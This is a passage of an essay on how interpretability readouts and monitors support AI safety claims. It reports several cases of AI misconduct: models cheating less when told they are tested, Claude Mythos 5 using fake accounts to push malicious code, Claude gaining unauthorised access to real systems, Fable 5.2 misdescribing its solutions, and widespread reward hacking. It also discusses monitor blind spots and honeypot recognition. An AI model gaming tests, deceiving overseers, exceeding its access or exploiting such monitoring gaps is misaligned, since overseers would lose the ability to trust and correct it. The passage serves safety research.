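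The most direct way to measure the effect is to change the conditions and watch what the model does. In *Fable 5.2 is a Step Change in Situational Awareness*, peralice (2026) used an environment that tempts models to cheat and added one sentence at the start of the prompt, saying that the environment was part of a benchmark measuring agent behaviour. Claude Fable 5.2's cheating fell from 34% of runs to 7%, while the earlier Fable 5.1's fell only from 57% to 53%. *Fable and Mythos 5.2* (Mowshowitz, 2026) explains that Fable 5.2 and Mythos 5.2 are the same underlying model with different safeguards, so the result bears on the 43% figure. The result comes from a few days' work on one environment, and peralice tested only this sentence because it had seemed the most telling change to the prompt in earlier experiments. It still shows the direction and size of the effect, which the readout scores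 don't.

Disagreement about whether models knew they were being tested can also leave a safety claim unsettled, even when everyone agrees on how the models behaved. During a test by the UK government's AI Security Institute (AISI), Claude Mythos 5 used fake accounts to press a real developer to approve malicious code. According to XenoSpectrum's *Anthropic's Claude Mythos 5 Used Fake Accounts to Push Malicious Code* (2026), Anthropic and AISI agreed that Mythos 5 was the most aggressive model tested but disagreed about why newer models behaved better. Users should see the improvement too if it came from better training, but they may not if the newer models merely recognised the test.

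### Readouts in a risk report

A company's overall safety claim doesn't normally rest on one label. Anthropic's *Risk Report* (August 2026) bases its case about misalignment on eight claims. Claim 3 is that a model is very unlikely to have severe, pervasive misalignment that Anthropic doesn't know about. Anthropic supports this with its experience of earlier models, experiments with training designed to produce bad behaviour, knowledge of how it trained these models, and its alignment assessment. Other claims concern the limits of what models can do covertly and the safeguards that would reduce the harm if something went wrong.

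Interpretability mainly informs the alignment assessment, as when Fraser-Taliente and colleagues used natural language autoencoders to audit Claude Opus 4.6 before its release. A wrong label would weaken that assessment, which is one of four supports for Claim 3. But the supports are not fully independent, because experience with earlier models includes the assessments of those models. If those assessments relied on the same mislabelled reading, the error would weaken both supports. Anthropic lists among the report's limitations that evaluation awareness may be more common than it believes.

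Anthropic published the report on 14 August. It raised the estimated risk of catastrophic harm from misalignment from "very low" in February to "low", according to The Next Web's *Anthropic ran 133 million contractor chats with its bioweapon filters off*. Anthropic's *System Card* (2026) for Fable 5.1 and Mythos 5.1 attributes the change to greater uncertainty after incidents in cybersecurity evaluations. Anthropic therefore cites model behaviour as the reason for the change, rather than evidence from a model's internals.

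The search for those incidents also shows how a finding of "no further cases" can be wrong even when no labels are involved. Anthropic's *An alignment assessment of recent cybersecurity incidents* (2026) describes a scan of about 141,000 transcripts that found three occasions on which Claude had gained unauthorised access to real systems. The scan had missed a set of transcripts, one of which contained a fourth incident. Anthropic then searched about 481 million transcripts for signs of internet access, such as web addresses, and had Claude review the 9.2 million flagged by that search. The review found the same four incidents and no others of similar or greater severity. A monitor for deception needs a proxy signal because it can't detect deception as directly as a program can find a web address.

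A label matters more when investigators ask why the models attacked real systems. The evaluators had told Claude that it was in a simulation without internet access, but a faulty configuration had connected it to the real internet. If the model believed the system it attacked was simulated, the remedy is different than if it knew the system was real. Lindsey writes that such investigations often depend on what a model was "thinking" when it acted. A readout that mentions a simulation could reflect a belief or only the words of the prompt, and the remedy depends on which it is.

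In October, METR, an organisation that evaluates AI models, reviewed the misalignment section of Anthropic's risk report. Jurkovic, Hua and Barnes (2026), in *Review of the "Misalignment in high-stakes settings" section in Anthropic's Risk Report*, call their review relatively lightweight because they worked only from Anthropic's internal version of the report. Anthropic could have vetoed publication, but it redacted nothing, and the reviewers didn't change their conclusions. Their best guess was that Anthropic was right to call the risk low, mainly because the models' capabilities were limited and less because of the safeguards or alignment training. But they judged the report "far from adequate for confidently ruling out misalignment" and weren't confident that Anthropic's methods would detect a higher risk. Examples that Anthropic had left out of the public version also made them think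 its monitoring was weaker than the public evidence suggested.

A safety claim that rests on a model's limited capabilities doesn't depend on whether any feature is labeled correctly. But that argument will weaken as models improve, and the claim will then have to rest more on the alignment assessment, including the readouts.

In a December 2026 statement, Lindsey explains why Anthropic's interpretability team expects to need such tools. Developers have mostly monitored models by reading their outputs and written reasoning. Mythos 5.2 is much better than earlier Claude models at solving problems without writing down its reasoning, and OpenAI has reported that the reasoning of its GPT-6 Astra is harder to monitor than its predecessor's. Anthropic already runs production monitors based on tools that translate activations into text, but the team does not yet consider these tools reliable enough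 to be a primary line of defence.

That seems the right position, because many specific claims in free-text descriptions turn out to be false. As a secondary monitor, such a tool can give people extra transcripts to investigate, and a false description wastes some of their time. If it were the primary monitor, people would also have to rely on it when they ignored the transcripts it didn't flag.

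### A monitor that needs no label

The calculations for the 10,000 transcripts used a catch rate and a false alarm rate, not the feature's label, "deception." If the engineer has measured both rates by checking what the model really did, she can call her monitor "4,117" and get the same results. Similarly, an airline that knows how well an aptitude score predicts flying performance doesn't need a theory of aptitude.

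Nanda and colleagues defend a research programme close to this view. Their team spent much of 2024 on SAEs, judging them largely by how accurately they rebuilt activations with few active features, and concluded that it had learned little about whether SAEs were useful. They now recommend "proxy tasks", objective tests on today's models whose results should change a researcher's mind about progress towards the real goal. For example, they had expected probes built on SAE features to generalise better to new kinds of data, but this was mostly false. SAEs also did no better than simple steering at suppressing evaluation awareness in Sonnet 4.5. Checking whether the features had sensible labels would not have revealed either result.

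Goodfire's *Models know when they're reward hacking* (2026) describes a monitor that suits this approach. Reward hacking means getting a high score without doing the task as intended, for instance by copying a solution from memory. Goodfire found it in 50% to 96% of runs across three capable open models and three common benchmarks. To detect it, the researchers compared average activations on simple made-up code examples and used the difference as a direction. They report that the resulting probes catch cases missed by language models that read the written reasoning, and that the probes work well beyond their training data. A developer could use such a probe to pause a training run, or to find and fix tasks that can't be completed honestly.

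Goodfire supports its interpretation of the direction with the internet texts that activate it most. One is about computers that manufacturers designed to do well only on speed tests, and another is about a program that cheated by hiding information in an image. The direction was found in code, so its activity on prose about cheating is encouraging. But top examples are weak evidence for a label, and these texts only describe cheating. The direction could also track awareness of tests, because all the runs came from benchmarks and Goodfire's account of reward hacking includes models that recognise an evaluation and reason about hidden tests. Runs in which a model recognises the benchmark but solves the task honestly would help to distinguish cheating from test awareness.

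A wrong label may not matter to a developer who only wants to pause bad runs. If the alarms usually coincide with copied answers, the probe is useful under either label. But she does need the right base rate. When 1% of transcripts were deceptive, a transcript that raised no alarm had a 0.10% chance of being deceptive, given a monitor that catches 90% of cases with a 1% false alarm rate. If the monitor performed equally well on reward hacking, a run that raised no alarm would have a 9% chance of involving hacking where half of all runs do, and a 71% chance where 96% do.

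*The pragmatic interpretability trap*, a reply to the DeepMind post, objects that researchers who judge their methods against simpler alternatives will keep whatever scores well, whether or not anyone understands the model better. Nanda and colleagues partly answer this by arguing that proxy tasks can test understanding. In one example, researchers gave a model a hidden goal, and other researchers had to discover it. I think Nanda and colleagues' approach is right for monitoring when conditions stay the same and people can check the outcomes.

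### When conditions change or nobody can see the outcome

Suppose the company measured its 90% catch rate on a service for interactive fiction, where the model lied to users almost only in conversations about swindler stories. It then deploys the same model as an accounting assistant, and the catch rate falls to 10%. The two columns of the table now describe the same monitor in two deployments. Given the label "deception", the engineer would have expected the same rate in both, while given "crime fiction", she would have expected it to fall. With no label, she would have had no reason to expect either result and would have had to measure the rate again.

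She can do that if the false figures conflict with records she can check, but even visible evidence is easy to misread. When peralice's group ran Fable 5.2 on the group's own benchmark, the model hardly ever cheated in most environments, but the automatic graders marked a few runs as cheating. After reading the model's explanations, peralice first assumed the graders were wrong. A closer look showed that the model had misdescribed its solutions, giving numbers slightly different from those in its code.

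In other cases, the engineer has nothing to compare the monitor's answer with. Suppose that only 10 of the 100 deceptive transcripts contain lies that anyone can check, and the monitor catches 9 of them. She measures a catch rate of 90%, but the monitor could have caught none or all of the other 90 lies, so its true rate could be anywhere from 9% to 99%. The lies she can check are also likely to be the clumsier ones. Nanda and colleagues similarly warn that a lie detector that catches only open admissions, such as "I should lie now", would do very well on a benchmark full of them and fail on strategic deception.

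If tests across several subjects and against close alternatives show that a feature responds to the model's own attempts to mislead, researchers have some reason to trust it on lies that nobody can check, which outcome data can't give them. The reason may be weak, because unverifiable lies could work differently inside the model.

Developers can also create outcomes they can check by setting up honeypots, artificial situations that tempt a model to misbehave. These are less informative if the model recognises them. *Where we are on evaluation awareness* reports that this was METR's main concern about the alignment assessment of Claude Opus 4.6, and that METR rated its agreement with the claim that the model couldn't hide misaligned goals as "Uncertain". To find out whether a honeypot fooled the model, developers use internal readouts of evaluation awareness. The engineer who wanted to avoid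 relying on a label for deception would then rely on a label for awareness of tests. An experiment like peralice's measures how a model behaves when someone tells it about a test, but it can't show what the model believed in a transcript where nobody told it.
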